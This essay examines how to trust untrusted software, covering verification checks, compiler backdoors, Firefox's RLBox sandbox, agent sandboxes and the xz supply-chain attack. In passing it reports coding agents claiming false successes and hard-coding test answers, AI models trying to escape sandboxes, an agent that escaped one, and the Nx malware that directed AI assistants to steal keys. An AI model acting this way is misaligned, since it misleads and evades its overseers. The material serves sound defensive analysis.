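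Writing more visible tests sometimes narrows the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but rose by 25 points on the C compiler task. Carlini's compiler did better, with a gap of 14.5 points, compared with a median of 55 for compilers that agents built against the benchmark's 46 visible tests. Carlini's agents worked with a far larger set of tests, which probably explains much of the difference.

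A better remedy is for the recipient to hold back some tests and run them personally, partly because coding agents sometimes report successes that did not happen. Hidden tests lose their value if the producer learns their contents, but fresh random tests avoid this problem. If the recipient draws n new tests for each of the producer's m attempts, the 95% bound becomes ln(20m)/n, which is about 3/n for one attempt and only about 10/n for a thousand. A generator such as Csmith can supply new tests indefinitely, but a compiler debugged against one generator for years may still fail on programs that the generator never produces.

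Leaks can be hard to spot. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, reran a coding benchmark while limiting agents' access to published fixes for the same bugs. Claude Opus 4.8's score at its highest setting fell from 91% to 82%.

Reading the code can also catch cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents short programming problems that were easy to cheat on, for example by writing the expected answers into the program. An AI judge that read the work was very good at detecting clear cases, and hidden tests added little. The result may not carry over to large programs, because a missing connection between two features in 50,000 lines is much harder to spot than a table of stored answers.

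### A million lines that people do use

Bun, a tool for running and building JavaScript software, is a larger example, and its AI-written version is in use. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner had an early version of Claude Fable 5 translate it from the language Zig into Rust. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, and Claude produced more than a million lines of Rust in 11 days. According to The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5*, about 64 copies of Claude worked in parallel, and the work cost roughly $165,000.

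Nobody could review that much code line by line. Sumner relied mainly on Bun's existing test suite, which makes about a million checks. The suite is written in TypeScript, so it could test the new version as easily as the old one. At least two other copies of Claude also reviewed each piece of code. They saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it, and were told to find what was wrong. One reviewer noticed that some new code, which had compiled without errors and looked plausible, released memory while another library was still using it.

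The Rust compiler also rejects many memory errors of this kind, except in sections the programmer marks as unsafe. That protection resembles a proof of one narrow property, and Claude could not bypass it by fitting the code to the tests.

Since Claude worked until the whole test suite passed, the 3/n bound does not apply to those million checks. Evidence from use is more independent. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, has run on the Rust version since 17 June 2026, and Sumner reports that "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) confirmed that his copy of Claude Code contained the new Bun. Users would quickly notice frequent crashes, so this is good evidence against common faults, but weak evidence against rare or silent ones.

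Prisma, a company that runs customers' programs in the cloud, tested the new version before adopting it. Its engineers compared it with the build they would otherwise have used, under conditions resembling their own workload, and chose it because it passed their tests and the other build failed them. They did not try to settle whether automatically translated software can be trusted in general, and a company with a different workload would have to run its own tests.

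### Checks that cost less than the work

For some computations, a recipient can check each answer directly, which avoids having to judge the program that produced it. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a method for checking the multiplication of matrices, or square grids of numbers. Suppose an untrusted program receives A and B and returns C as their product:

```
A = | 1  2 |    B = | 5  6 |    C = | 19  22 |
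    | 3  4 |        | 7  8 |        | 43  51 |
```

The last entry is wrong, since 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 is 50. To find the error without multiplying A by B, the recipient picks a random list r of zeros and ones. They multiply B by r, multiply A by the result, and compare this with C times r. If C is correct, the two always agree. In this example there are four possible choices of r:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
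|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Error missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error found |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error found |

The check finds the error half the time, and it finds any other wrong answer, of any size, at least that often. To see why, let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. Entry i of Dr is d times rⱼ, plus terms that do not involve rⱼ. Changing rⱼ from 0 to 1 changes that entry by d, so at most one of the two values can make it zero. Each round therefore misses an error with probability at most 1/2, and k independent rounds all miss it with probability at most 1 in 2ᵏ.

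For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the ordinary method of multiplying takes a billion multiplications. One round of the check takes at most three million. Twenty rounds take at most 60 million and miss an error less than once in a million times. (Computers often round the numbers in large matrices, in which case the recipient has to allow for small differences.)

This guarantee holds even if the producer is hostile, as long as the recipient picks r after receiving C. A producer who knew r in advance could choose a wrong C that agreed with AB on that one list. The tests also don't have to resemble any intended use. Both advantages exist because a single wrong entry in C affects at least half of the possible checks. An ordinary program, however, can be wrong on one input and right on all the others.

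Other problems have certificates, extra information that makes an answer easy to check. *Automation and Validation* mentions certificates for optimisation, equations and prime numbers. Suppose a program has to make x + y as large as possible while keeping x + 2y ≤ 4 and 2x + y ≤ 5, and it returns x = 2, y = 1, for a total of 3. Anyone can confirm that these values obey both limits, but that doesn't rule out a better solution. The certificate is the instruction to add the two limits, which gives 3x + 3y ≤ 9. So x + y can never exceed 3, and the answer is the best possible. Problems of this type with thousands of variables have certificates of the same form.

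A consistency check, such as confirming that the money entering a set of accounts equals the money leaving, is not a certificate, because some wrong answers pass it along with every correct one.

Around 1990 Manuel Blum and colleagues developed a general theory of programs that check their own work, and showed that some faulty programs can be used safely. Suppose a program should multiply a number x by a fixed secret number and keep only the remainder after division by N, but it is wrong for 1% of inputs. To get the answer for x, the user picks a random r, runs the program on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each input on its own is uniformly random, so the chance that either answer is wrong is at most 2%, and a majority vote over several values of r makes the chance of error much smaller. This works for every x, including one that an attacker has chosen as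 a trigger. It fails if the program can store earlier inputs and adapt its answers to them.

A similar method for compilers is translation validation, in which a separate tool tries to show that each piece of machine code does the same thing as its source. The recipient then has to trust the tool instead of the compiler. For most software, such as a web browser or a payroll system, no known certificate covers everything the user cares about.

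### A compiler that hides its own backdoor

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, used a compiler to show how little a recipient may learn from reading source code. His 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* describes an attack in four steps:

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiles the program that checks users' passwords, it adds a secret password that always works.
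2. The attacker adds a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiles a new version of itself, it inserts both changes.
3. The attacker compiles this source and installs the resulting program as the official compiler.
4. The attacker removes both changes from the source.

The source code of both the compiler and the password program is now clean. But people normally build each version of a compiler with the previous one, so the installed compiler puts the backdoor into its successor, which does the same to the next version. Ordinary tests will not find the backdoor, because the compiler behaves correctly on every program except two.

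A dishonest author of a compiler like Claude's would not need all four steps. The author could leave the first change in the source, because hardly anyone reads 100,000 lines of AI-written Rust. There is no sign that Claude did this, but neither the 99% pass rate nor Regehr's 400,000 clean tests would rule it out, since a random program is extremely unlikely to look like the password program.

David A. Wheeler developed a defence against Thompson's attack, called diverse double-compiling, which uses a second compiler from an unrelated source. Suppose a recipient has the source of a compiler and a suspect program that someone supposedly built from it:

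1. Compile the source with the second compiler. This produces a new compiler whose machine code differs from the suspect's, because a different tool generated it, but which should behave in the same way.
2. Use this new compiler to compile the same source again.
3. Compare the result, bit for bit, with what the suspect compiler produces from that source, and with the suspect itself.

Both compilers follow the same source, so they should produce identical output from the same input unless the suspect inserts something that isn't in the source. Wheeler tried the method on GCC, where the outputs matched, and on a Lisp compiler with a planted trap, which the comparison exposed.

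The method assumes that the second compiler translates this source correctly and does not contain the same trap. Compilation must also be repeatable, so that the same input always gives the same bits, which is the aim of reproducible builds. The computer and operating system must be trustworthy too. Even then, a match shows only that the program corresponds to its source, so a backdoor written openly into source that nobody has read would go undetected.

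Claude's compiler could not undergo this check by itself, because it compiles C but is written in Rust. A recipient would apply the method to the Rust compiler that builds it. But Claude's compiler could serve as the second compiler in a check on an older one written in C. The programs it produces run slowly, but that wouldn't matter here, and a mistranslation would probably cause a mismatch for someone to investigate rather than a false match. It would have to use its own assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, because using GCC's would bring back some of the software under suspicion.

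## Running unaudited libraries in a sandbox in Firefox

A recipient who can't rule out a bug or a backdoor in a program can still limit what the program can do. The web browser Firefox does this by running several libraries written by outsiders in sandboxes, environments that restrict what a program can read, change or send.

Browsers use dozens of outside libraries to decode images, video, fonts and compressed pages. Most of this code is in C, where one mistake can let an attacker overwrite memory, and much of the input comes from strangers. *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer* (Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2020) found that 93% of 500 popular websites load images or other media from another web address. Browsers already ran web pages in separate processes with little access to the rest of the computer, but a bug in a video library could still give an attacker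 access to everything in the page's process, such as the user's Gmail account.

Narayan and colleagues built RLBox, which puts a single library in a sandbox inside the process that uses it. They wanted to do this without changing or studying the libraries, and wrote that "we do not necessarily understand their internals, nor do we want to".

### From C to WebAssembly and back

WebAssembly is a low-level code format that lets browsers run programs from websites safely. Mozilla's *WebAssembly and Back Again* (2021) describes how Mozilla, which makes Firefox, uses it when building the browser:

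1. The compiler Clang translates the library's C or C++ code into WebAssembly.
2. A tool called wasm2c translates the WebAssembly back into C.
3. Clang compiles this new C code into machine code, together with the rest of Firefox.

The detour through WebAssembly prevents the library from jumping to unexpected parts of Firefox and from reading or writing memory outside a region set aside for it. A pointer in ordinary C can refer to any address in the process, but in WebAssembly it is a position counted from the start of the library's own region, so no pointer value refers to Firefox's own memory. If a bug makes the library write to position 5,000, the write lands 5,000 bytes into that region, or the library stops with an error if the region is smaller than that.

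A hijacked library can still corrupt the memory in its own sandbox, so if websites shared a sandbox, a malicious image from one site could alter another site's images. Narayan and colleagues' experiments used a separate sandbox for each combination of browser process, library, source website and type of content. Firefox itself creates a new sandbox for each font that needs Graphite, a library for drawing certain complex fonts.

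### Checking what comes out

Firefox has to use the library's results, and a hijacked library can return anything. For example, a JPEG library reports which row of the picture it has reached, and Firefox uses that number to work out where in its memory to put the pixels. If the library reports row 5,000 of a 600-row picture, Firefox will write outside the picture's memory, which lets the attacker corrupt memory outside the sandbox without breaking the sandbox itself.

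RLBox therefore marks every value from the library as "tainted". The compiler treats a tainted number as a different type from an ordinary one and refuses to build Firefox if a programmer uses it where an ordinary number belongs. In simplified form:

```
row = sandbox.call(current_row)            // tainted
place = start + row * width                // also tainted
write(place, pixels)                       // error: will not compile

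safe_row = row.verify(0 <= row < height)   // ordinary number
write(start + safe_row * width, pixels)    // accepted
```

The programmer writes the check on values that come from the sandbox, and the compiler ensures that it isn't left out. Mozilla says relying on developers to remember which values came from the sandbox had proved unworkable.

Some values sit in memory that Firefox and the library share, so the library could change the row number after Firefox checks it but before Firefox uses it. RLBox provides functions that copy such a value out of shared memory before the check, or confirm that it has not changed since. RLBox also limits which Firefox functions the library can call.

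These checks make a value safe for Firefox to use, but they don't show that it is correct. If the library reports row 7 when it has reached row 8, the check passes and the picture comes out garbled. RLBox lets the pixels through unchecked because any sequence of bytes is a valid picture.

### Cost and coverage

On average, moving a library into RLBox added about 180 lines to Firefox and took a little over two days for the four libraries where the researchers recorded the time. Across six libraries, RLBox identified 100 places that needed a check, and the researchers covered them with 35 different checks of a few lines each. Writing these checks was the hardest part, because the programmer has to know which values are legitimate.

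With all six libraries in sandboxes, pages on 11 websites loaded 3% more slowly and peak memory use rose by 25%. Running each sandbox in its own process instead slowed loading by 13%, or by 167% in a simple version of that design. Decoders and the browser call each other constantly, and each call took 0.22 microseconds with RLBox's in-process sandbox but 7.4 microseconds with the simple separate process.

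Those figures come from a prototype that used an older isolation tool. In early 2020, Graphite became the first library to ship in a WebAssembly sandbox. Its code ran 85% slower in a deliberately heavy test, but users would not notice, because pages spend far more time on the network and on large media files. By the end of 2021 Firefox also isolated Hunspell (spell checking) and Ogg (audio and video), and Mozilla planned to add Expat (XML) and Woff2 (compressed fonts) in the next version. Mozilla's *RLBox sandboxing* lists all five as isolated, along with the audio library SoundTouch.

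None of these six was in the 2020 experiment, which covered image, video and audio decoders and the decompression library zlib. The decoders that motivated much of the research therefore still run without this protection. So does the image library libwebp. According to a comment on Mozilla's *Bug 1673529*, the page that tracks this work, a flaw in libwebp forced an emergency release of Firefox. Mozilla says that some components share too much memory with the rest of the browser to suit RLBox, and that others would be slowed down too much.

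### When containment is enough

A sandbox removes none of a library's bugs. It lowers the loss from a fault, which can be enough to justify using the library, but leaves the chance of a fault where it was. How far the loss falls depends on how the fault does its harm. Let D be the damage a fault could do directly to the rest of the system, O the damage from wrong output, and q the chance that the fault also gets past the sandbox. The loss that remains is

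O + qD.

Suppose that a fault in an image decoder would cause a loss of 500 without a sandbox, 495 from direct damage and 5 from garbled pictures. If the sandbox fails to prevent the direct damage one time in ten, the expected loss from a fault is 49.5 + 5, or 54.5. This is below 99, the most a recipient can accept when 1% of artifacts are faulty and a sound one is worth 1. For a program that calculates doses of medicine, the proportions might be reversed, with 5 from direct damage and 495 from wrong doses. Even a perfect sandbox would then lower the loss only from 500 to 495.

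Sandboxing therefore suits artifacts whose interface is narrow enough for a few checks to cover everything that crosses it, and whose outputs are harmless or easy to check. Narayan and colleagues consider it largely pointless for the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs in web pages. An attacker who controls the engine already controls the page, even if a sandbox limits the memory the engine can reach.

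Unlike proof-carrying code, a sandbox requires nothing from the producer. It also gives the recipient more time to respond to flaws. Mozilla expects to rush less when somebody discloses a flaw in an isolated library.

### Leaks from a confined program

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer can run someone else's program on private data without the program passing the data to its owner. A cautious customer gives the program only what it needs for the job, a principle now known as least privilege. The program must also keep nothing between calls, or it could store the data until its owner next used it. Lampson showed that data can still escape through less obvious routes:

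- The program can encode a few bits in the size of the bill, since its owner receives a copy.
- It can open and close a file that only one program may use at a time. Another program tests whether the file is free and reads one bit from each test.
- It can alternate between heavy computing and idling. Another program notices the computer slowing down and speeding up.

Lampson called system load a covert channel, because nobody intended it to carry information. His less demanding remedy was to limit how fast such a channel can leak, but this protects large files better than short secrets. A 256-bit encryption key leaks in just over four minutes at one bit per second, and in under 11 days even at one bit per hour. Lecture slides from Purdue University summarise a 1975 reply by Steven Lipner, who concluded that leaks through storage could be closed with little penalty, but that closing covert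 channels seemed to require an unreasonable loss of performance.

Narayan and colleagues did not design RLBox to stop leaks through timing, partly because websites can already learn about each other that way without exploiting a browser bug. This is reasonable for a font library, which sees little worth stealing, but it would be a poor choice for an untrusted program that summarises medical records, because that program has to read private data to do its job.

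### Flaws in the sandbox

Firefox's protection depends on Clang, wasm2c, RLBox and the handwritten checks. Mozilla claims that even an unknown flaw in an isolated library should pose no threat to Firefox, "assuming we did it right". It pays researchers who find a way past the sandbox, even if they haven't found a bug in the isolated library.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) lists a flaw in RLBox's own handling of values that cross the sandbox boundary, among many bugs that AI models helped to find. The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026) reports two more in Cranelift, which turns WebAssembly into machine code. Firefox's first version of RLBox used Cranelift, but Mozilla switched to wasm2c because a second code generator added complexity.

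Someone attacking through a malicious font needs two flaws, one in the font library and one in the sandbox. A hostile library author needs only the sandbox flaw, because the author can write the attack into the library. So q is higher for a hostile producer than for an honest one whose bugs other people exploit.

Extra layers of protection help. An attacker who escapes an RLBox sandbox is still inside the page's process, which has its own sandbox. Mozilla's logs record AI models repeatedly trying to escape that process by one route, which an earlier change to the browser's design had blocked.

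### Harm carried by the output

Lampson also mentioned the danger that the program "may not perform as advertised". He saw no general technical solution other than certifying the program, but he pointed out that wrong outputs leave the customer with evidence for a claim, which a leak usually doesn't.

A sandbox does not prevent harm from using a program's wrong output, and people may notice that harm too late or find that money cannot make up for it. For example, a sandboxed program can return the wrong dose of a medicine, which a patient then takes. Similarly, a flawed bridge design does damage only after somebody builds the bridge. A range check like the ones in RLBox would catch a dose a thousand times too large, but probably not one that is twice what a particular child should have.

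A sandboxed library can also do harm through the code it outputs. Web pages often arrive compressed, and zlib unpacks their JavaScript along with their text. A hijacked copy of zlib could rewrite that JavaScript, which the browser would then run with all the page's privileges. Giving each website its own sandbox stops one site from attacking another this way, but it doesn't protect against a hostile author of zlib, whose code would be in every sandbox. If the browser had a trusted digital fingerprint of the original script, it could detect any change, even one made by a hostile library.

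### Sandboxes for AI-written code

AI coding agents need much wider access than a font library does, because they read a project's source code, run commands and often download other software. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, says containers are widely used to run AI-written code. A container gives a program its own view of the file system but shares the host computer's kernel, the core of its operating system. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) warns that a program can therefore escape through a single kernel vulnerability, and recommends stronger barriers for generated code. One option is gVisor, which puts a second kernel between the program and the real one, and another is a lightweight virtual machine with its own kernel. The paper also recommends a fresh sandbox for each session, which enforces Lampson's rule against keeping anything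 between calls.

Anthropic's coding agent can restrict access to both files and the network. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that each restriction depends on the other, because an agent with network access could send out any secret files it can read, and one with free access to files could easily escape the sandbox and gain network access.

Many people run coding agents without a sandbox. In July 2026, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), five of eleven agent systems had no sandbox by default: Mistral Vibe, Pi, OpenCode, Aider and OpenClaw. Claude Code had one that users could turn on, and OpenAI had invested more in Codex's sandbox than the other developers had in theirs. For *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) surveyed 68 users of coding agents and found that 26 (38%) currently used a sandbox. Of the 35 who had never used one, 60% had never considered it. The survey was informal,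 and a third of respondents worked in security, so use among programmers in general may be lower.

Public evidence on how well these sandboxes hold consists mostly of individual failures, which do not give a failure rate. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic prefers fixed technical limits to permission prompts or the model's own safeguards. Anthropic revised its designs after failures at the boundaries and along network routes it had deliberately left open. Prasakis also cites a case in which an OpenAI agent system escaped its sandbox and reached another company's systems. A recipient should therefore not treat q as zero for a capable agent.

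Even a sandbox that works as intended may not protect the files the agent is working on. Prasakis's sandbox, like several others, gives the agent the project folder, so the agent can change or delete anything in it. Codex keeps the project's `.git` folder read-only even when the agent may edit the rest of the project. That folder can contain scripts that later run on the developer's machine, outside the sandbox.

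The finished code leaves the sandbox too. Once a developer adds it to a payroll system, for example, it has whatever access that system has. The sandbox protected the computer the agent worked on, but the developer still needs tests, proofs or a second sandbox for the finished program before relying on it.

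## The xz backdoor and the records kept about software

Recipients can also judge a program by its provenance, meaning who wrote it, how it was built, and whether anyone altered it on the way. In 2024 a backdoor in xz Utils, a set of compression tools, got past the provenance checks used by Linux distributions, the organisations that assemble Linux systems from thousands of separate programs. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), nearly 30,000 packages in the distributions Debian and Ubuntu used xz.

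Lasse Collin maintained xz as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), by the programmer Russ Cox, begins in October 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan sent Collin a small, harmless patch. Jia Tan went on to send useful patches. In 2022 several other people complained by email that Collin was too slow and urged him to hand the project over. Their addresses appeared almost nowhere else, and Cox thinks these people were probably fake. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 published a release.

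The backdoor arrived in February 2024 in two parts:

- Jia Tan added machine code to the public source, hidden in two files that looked like test data. A compression library needs many such files, some of them deliberately corrupt, and nobody can read them like ordinary code.
- Jia Tan altered a build script to extract the machine code and insert it into the finished library. The altered script was only in the release file, the archive that most distributions download to build xz.

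Administrators use an SSH server to log in to a machine remotely. On Debian, Fedora and some other systems, this server loads a library that in turn loads xz. The backdoor used this to replace a function the server calls when it checks login keys. Anyone with one particular private key could then run any command on the machine without logging in.

Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, noticed that SSH logins on a pre-release version of Debian were using too much processor time. He reports in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) that a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to xz and published a warning on 29 March, 34 days after the first release that contained the backdoor. By then the backdoor had reached mostly pre-release systems.

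### Checks that passed, and checks that would have failed

Distributions commonly check that a release file has a valid signature from a known developer, and the backdoored xz releases had one. Collin, writing as Larhzu, confirms in *xz backdoor* that Jia Tan created and signed them. Persson pointed out on a Fedora mailing list that Fedora's package had included Jia Tan's public key since May 2023. The signature would have been valid under both explanations Persson considered possible, a long-prepared attack or a thief who had taken over an honest developer's key and accounts.

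OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests important open-source programs by running them on many generated inputs, also covered xz. In 2023 Jia Tan submitted a request to the project to turn off the feature that the backdoor later used, citing a compatibility problem. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) describes how a bot marked the request as ready to merge because Jia Tan was a listed contact for xz and had contributed to it before.

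A packager could have compared the release file with the public source. But *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*, written by a Debian developer, concludes that even a diligent packager would not have found the backdoor with reasonable effort. Release files often contain generated build scripts that are missing from the public source. In a later, clean release of xz, one of these scripts had more than 26,000 lines. The altered script had a suspicious version number, 30 where the genuine one had 3, but only a very experienced user of the build tools might have noticed.

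Building from the public source would have kept the backdoor out, because the hidden code did nothing without the altered script. Lins and colleagues looked at 61 Debian packages that popular internet-facing servers depend on and found that only 10 used the archive generated automatically from the public source. If that had been standard practice, Jia Tan would have had to put the script in the public source too, where more people might have seen it.

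Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, proposes building xz twice, once from the release file and once from the public source, and comparing the finished programs. Nobody has to read the build scripts, because harmless differences between them should not change the programs. However, the builds have to run in an environment that triggers the backdoor. Freund found that the malicious script acted only during Debian-style or Fedora-style package builds, so the two programs might still have matched on NixOS, the distribution Malka works on.

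*Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) suggests requiring signatures from two of three parties, such as a developer, a distribution and an outside auditor. An attacker would then have to steal a second key or get the release past another person's inspection. The benefit depends on how careful that inspection is. Collin himself, for example, had reworked and accepted the 2023 change that the backdoor used to get into the SSH server.

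Lins and colleagues suggest isolating decompression code in separate, sandboxed processes, which would have kept the backdoor out of the SSH server's memory even if nobody had suspected the code.

### One package and all its records

Suppose an AI agent writes gridread, an imaginary package that reads spreadsheets. Its only fault is that it silently drops the last row of any file with more than 100,000 rows. The company that runs the agent keeps every kind of record now available.

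**Signature.** The company computes a short fingerprint of the package, called a hash, and signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the file has not changed since it was signed. Kalu and Davis (2025), in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*, point out that this check still works after the file has passed through mirrors and internal company stores, where the original registry's security no longer applies. The recipient must find out separately whose key it is.

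Developers can lose their signing keys or have them stolen, so Sigstore, an open-source signing service, issues short-lived certificates instead. Each certificate names an account or an automated workflow, and Sigstore records the signature in a public transparency log that nobody can alter unnoticed. If a thief signs a fake copy of gridread in the company's name, the company can find the entry, provided somebody is watching the log.

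A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the libraries inside gridread and their versions. When someone discovers a flaw in a library, recipients can search their SBOMs to see whether they are affected. An incomplete SBOM can give false reassurance, for example if the agent copied code from a library without declaring it.

**Build provenance** is a statement of which source and process produced the file. SLSA, a widely used standard, grades how hard the statement is to fake. According to SLSA's *Build*, a level 1 statement is trivial to forge. At level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs the statement, which protects against tampering after the build. At level 3, the service also prevents builds from influencing each other and keeps the signing key away from the build steps, which protects against tampering during the build. The latest version of the standard has a separate track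 for the source code.

The **in-toto** framework covers the whole chain of steps. The company specifies who may write, review and build gridread, and each party signs the hashes of what it received and what it produced. A recipient can then confirm that the build service used the code the reviewer approved, but not that the reviewer read it properly.

In a **reproducible build**, an outsider builds gridread from the same source with the same tools and gets an identical file, so recipients no longer have to trust the build service. Someone still has to check the source, as in the defence against Thompson's compiler attack.

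**Model signing.** If gridread includes a small AI model, the company can hash every weight file and sign the list of hashes. Recipients can then confirm that they have the weights the company published, but not whether those weights contain hidden behaviour. Retraining the model to check the weights, as one might rebuild software from source, costs about as much as the original training and rarely produces identical weights.

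Together these records can establish which source and build service produced gridread, under whose identity, and that nobody has altered it since. They can also include the name of the AI system that wrote it, but the recipient must trust the company about that, because a person could have used the agent's account. Asking the AI to write gridread again wouldn't settle who wrote it, since the second version would probably differ.

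The package still drops the last row. If t is the chance that someone tampered with an artifact and m is the chance that the producer's own work is faulty, then p is roughly t + m when both are small. The records reduce only t. If t is 0.5% and m is 1%, perfect records lower p from 1.5% to 1%, which is still five times the break-even point for a loss of 500.

With xz, the producer was the attacker, so most of the danger was in m:

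| Record | Likely effect in the xz case |
|---|---|
| Signature or log entry | Valid, because the attacker was an authorised signer |
| List of components | No warning, but a quicker search for affected machines afterwards |
| Level 3 provenance, with releases built only from public source | Jia Tan would have had to publish the altered script |
| in-toto | A failure only if the rules barred maintainers from adding files to a release |
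| Rebuild from the release file | A match, since both builds would contain the backdoor |
| Rebuild from the public source | A mismatch, if done on a targeted system |

### How much software has these records

According to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, introduced signed provenance records in 2023, and PyPI, its counterpart for Python, did so in 2024. Such a record, called an attestation, can link a file to the exact version of the source code that produced it (PyPI, 2024). In 2025, 17% of uploads to PyPI included one (PyPI, 2025). Adoption is lower when counted by package. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) studied four registries and found attestations for the latest release of only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry.

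Solarin and colleagues also tried to rebuild 34,005 packages automatically, using only public information. For npm packages without attestations, 50.9% of the rebuilds finished and 52.9% of those matched the published package, so about 27% passed overall. About 65% passed on Crates.io, the Rust registry, where packages usually record which version of the source they came from. These figures somewhat overstate the success rate because the sample left out packages with no link to a public repository.

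Most of the mismatches examined had ordinary causes, such as a newer version of a build tool, so a mismatch is weak evidence of an attack. Suppose one npm package in 10,000 has been tampered with and tampering always causes a mismatch. Since 47% of finished rebuilds fail to match, a mismatch raises the chance of tampering only to about 1 in 4,700. The check will become much more useful if projects record their build tools precisely enough to make harmless mismatches rare.

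Missing provenance can also be a warning. On 31 March 2026, an attacker used a stolen npm account to publish two malicious versions of axios, a popular library for web requests. An optional setting in the package manager pnpm refuses any release with weaker evidence of provenance than an earlier release of the same package. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found that this setting blocked the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages. Fourteen of those 16 were blocked because of a single security fix that a maintainer had published by hand.

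The setting can work only if earlier releases had evidence to compare with, and only 17.5% of the attacked packages in Santos-Grueiro's census had such releases. In 15 of the 17 cases the setting flagged, attackers could have got past it by adding evidence themselves. Refusing releases less than a day old would have kept out 36 of 41 malicious releases, because registries removed them within a day. A one-day wait would not have helped with xz, which took more than a month to expose.

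In 2026 attackers also published malware with genuine provenance. SLSA (2026) describes how one group planted code in a build cache used by TanStack, a family of web programming libraries. When the official release process loaded the cache, the code stole a temporary credential from the build machine's memory. The attackers used it to publish 84 malicious packages, whose attestations named the correct source and workflow. The attack began with one build influencing another, which level 3 is supposed to prevent.

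According to the security research group Unit 42, an attacker took over a Red Hat employee's GitHub account in June and added malicious code to several projects without review. The official build process then produced at least 32 packages containing the code, with valid SLSA provenance records. The records accurately described a process that the attacker controlled.

### Attacks through AI tools, and new rules

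AI coding tools give attackers other ways to attack. In August 2025 attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular build tool, which instructed AI assistants already installed on victims' computers to search for passwords and keys. AI models also sometimes recommend packages that do not exist, and an attacker can register one of those names and wait for people or agents to install the package. Its provenance can be flawless, because the attacker really is its publisher, so the recipient also needs to ask why this package was chosen over an established one.

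Open-source projects have responded to AI-written code in different ways. QEMU, which emulates computers, decided in 2025 to decline code believed to be AI-generated, on the grounds that contributors cannot certify their right to submit it. Fedora's policy of the same year allows AI assistance if the contributor takes responsibility for the work and discloses significant use. The Linux kernel project asks contributors in its guidelines to name the tool in an "Assisted-by" line, and only a person may certify the patch.

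All these rules rely on honest contributors, since a maintainer usually cannot tell how someone wrote a patch. Requiring a named person to take responsibility gives an honest contributor a reason to read the AI's work before submitting it. That requirement would not have stopped Jia Tan, who was willing to take responsibility for every change.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on companies that sell software or connected devices. It requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities from 11 September 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most other duties start on 11 December 2027. These include assessing security risks, checking outside components, fixing vulnerabilities during a support period, and keeping an SBOM.

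The SBOM has to cover at least the product's top-level dependencies, so it can miss a library like xz, which SSH servers loaded only through another library. The Act largely exempts people who develop open-source software without commercial aims, so a hobby project like Collin's would have few obligations, but a company that sells a product containing xz must take care in choosing it. This makes a party that earns money from the software responsible for checking it, though the company will often receive the same release file and valid signature that Debian did.

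### What a track record shows

Jia Tan wrote more than 500 patches across several projects, according to *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025). Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a method that has always succeeded puts the chance that the next patch is bad, after 500 good ones, at 1 in 502. That is just below the break-even point of 1 in 501, so a recipient who relied on the formula would have accepted the backdoor.

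The formula assumes that the next patch comes from the same process as the earlier ones. This is reasonable for honest mistakes, because a careless programmer will almost certainly make some in 500 patches. But an infiltrator deliberately avoids mistakes until the attack. An honest expert and an infiltrator are then equally likely to produce good work, so good work doesn't help distinguish them.

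Suppose that out of 1,000 newcomers to open-source projects, 799 are careful, 200 are careless and one is an infiltrator. A long trial period removes the careless ones, leaving the infiltrator as one of 800. That risk is still acceptable at a loss of 500. But suppose only one in twenty of the careful contributors wants the power to publish releases, while the infiltrator certainly does. The infiltrator is then one of about 41 candidates, and the risk is more than ten times the break-even point. These numbers are invented, but they show why a record that justifies accepting someone's patches may not justify letting them publish releases.

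Having to build a track record does add to the work of an attack. Jia Tan spent more than two years on this one, which most criminals would not do. A good reputation also gives its owner something to lose, though less so if it belongs to a pseudonym the owner can abandon. Lins and colleagues suggest verifying the identity of new maintainers, as Debian does in person, but they note that attackers can steal identities or bribe the people behind them. Public identification could also endanger developers of privacy tools in some countries.

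An AI agent can write 500 sound patches in days, so a long record no longer shows that anybody worked for years to build it. But thousands of users may run the same model on similar tasks, which provides far more evidence about its ordinary mistakes than any one programmer's career could. That evidence applies to a particular model and kind of work, and the producer may replace the model next month. It is also weak evidence about high-stakes work if the model behaves differently when it detects that the stakes are high.

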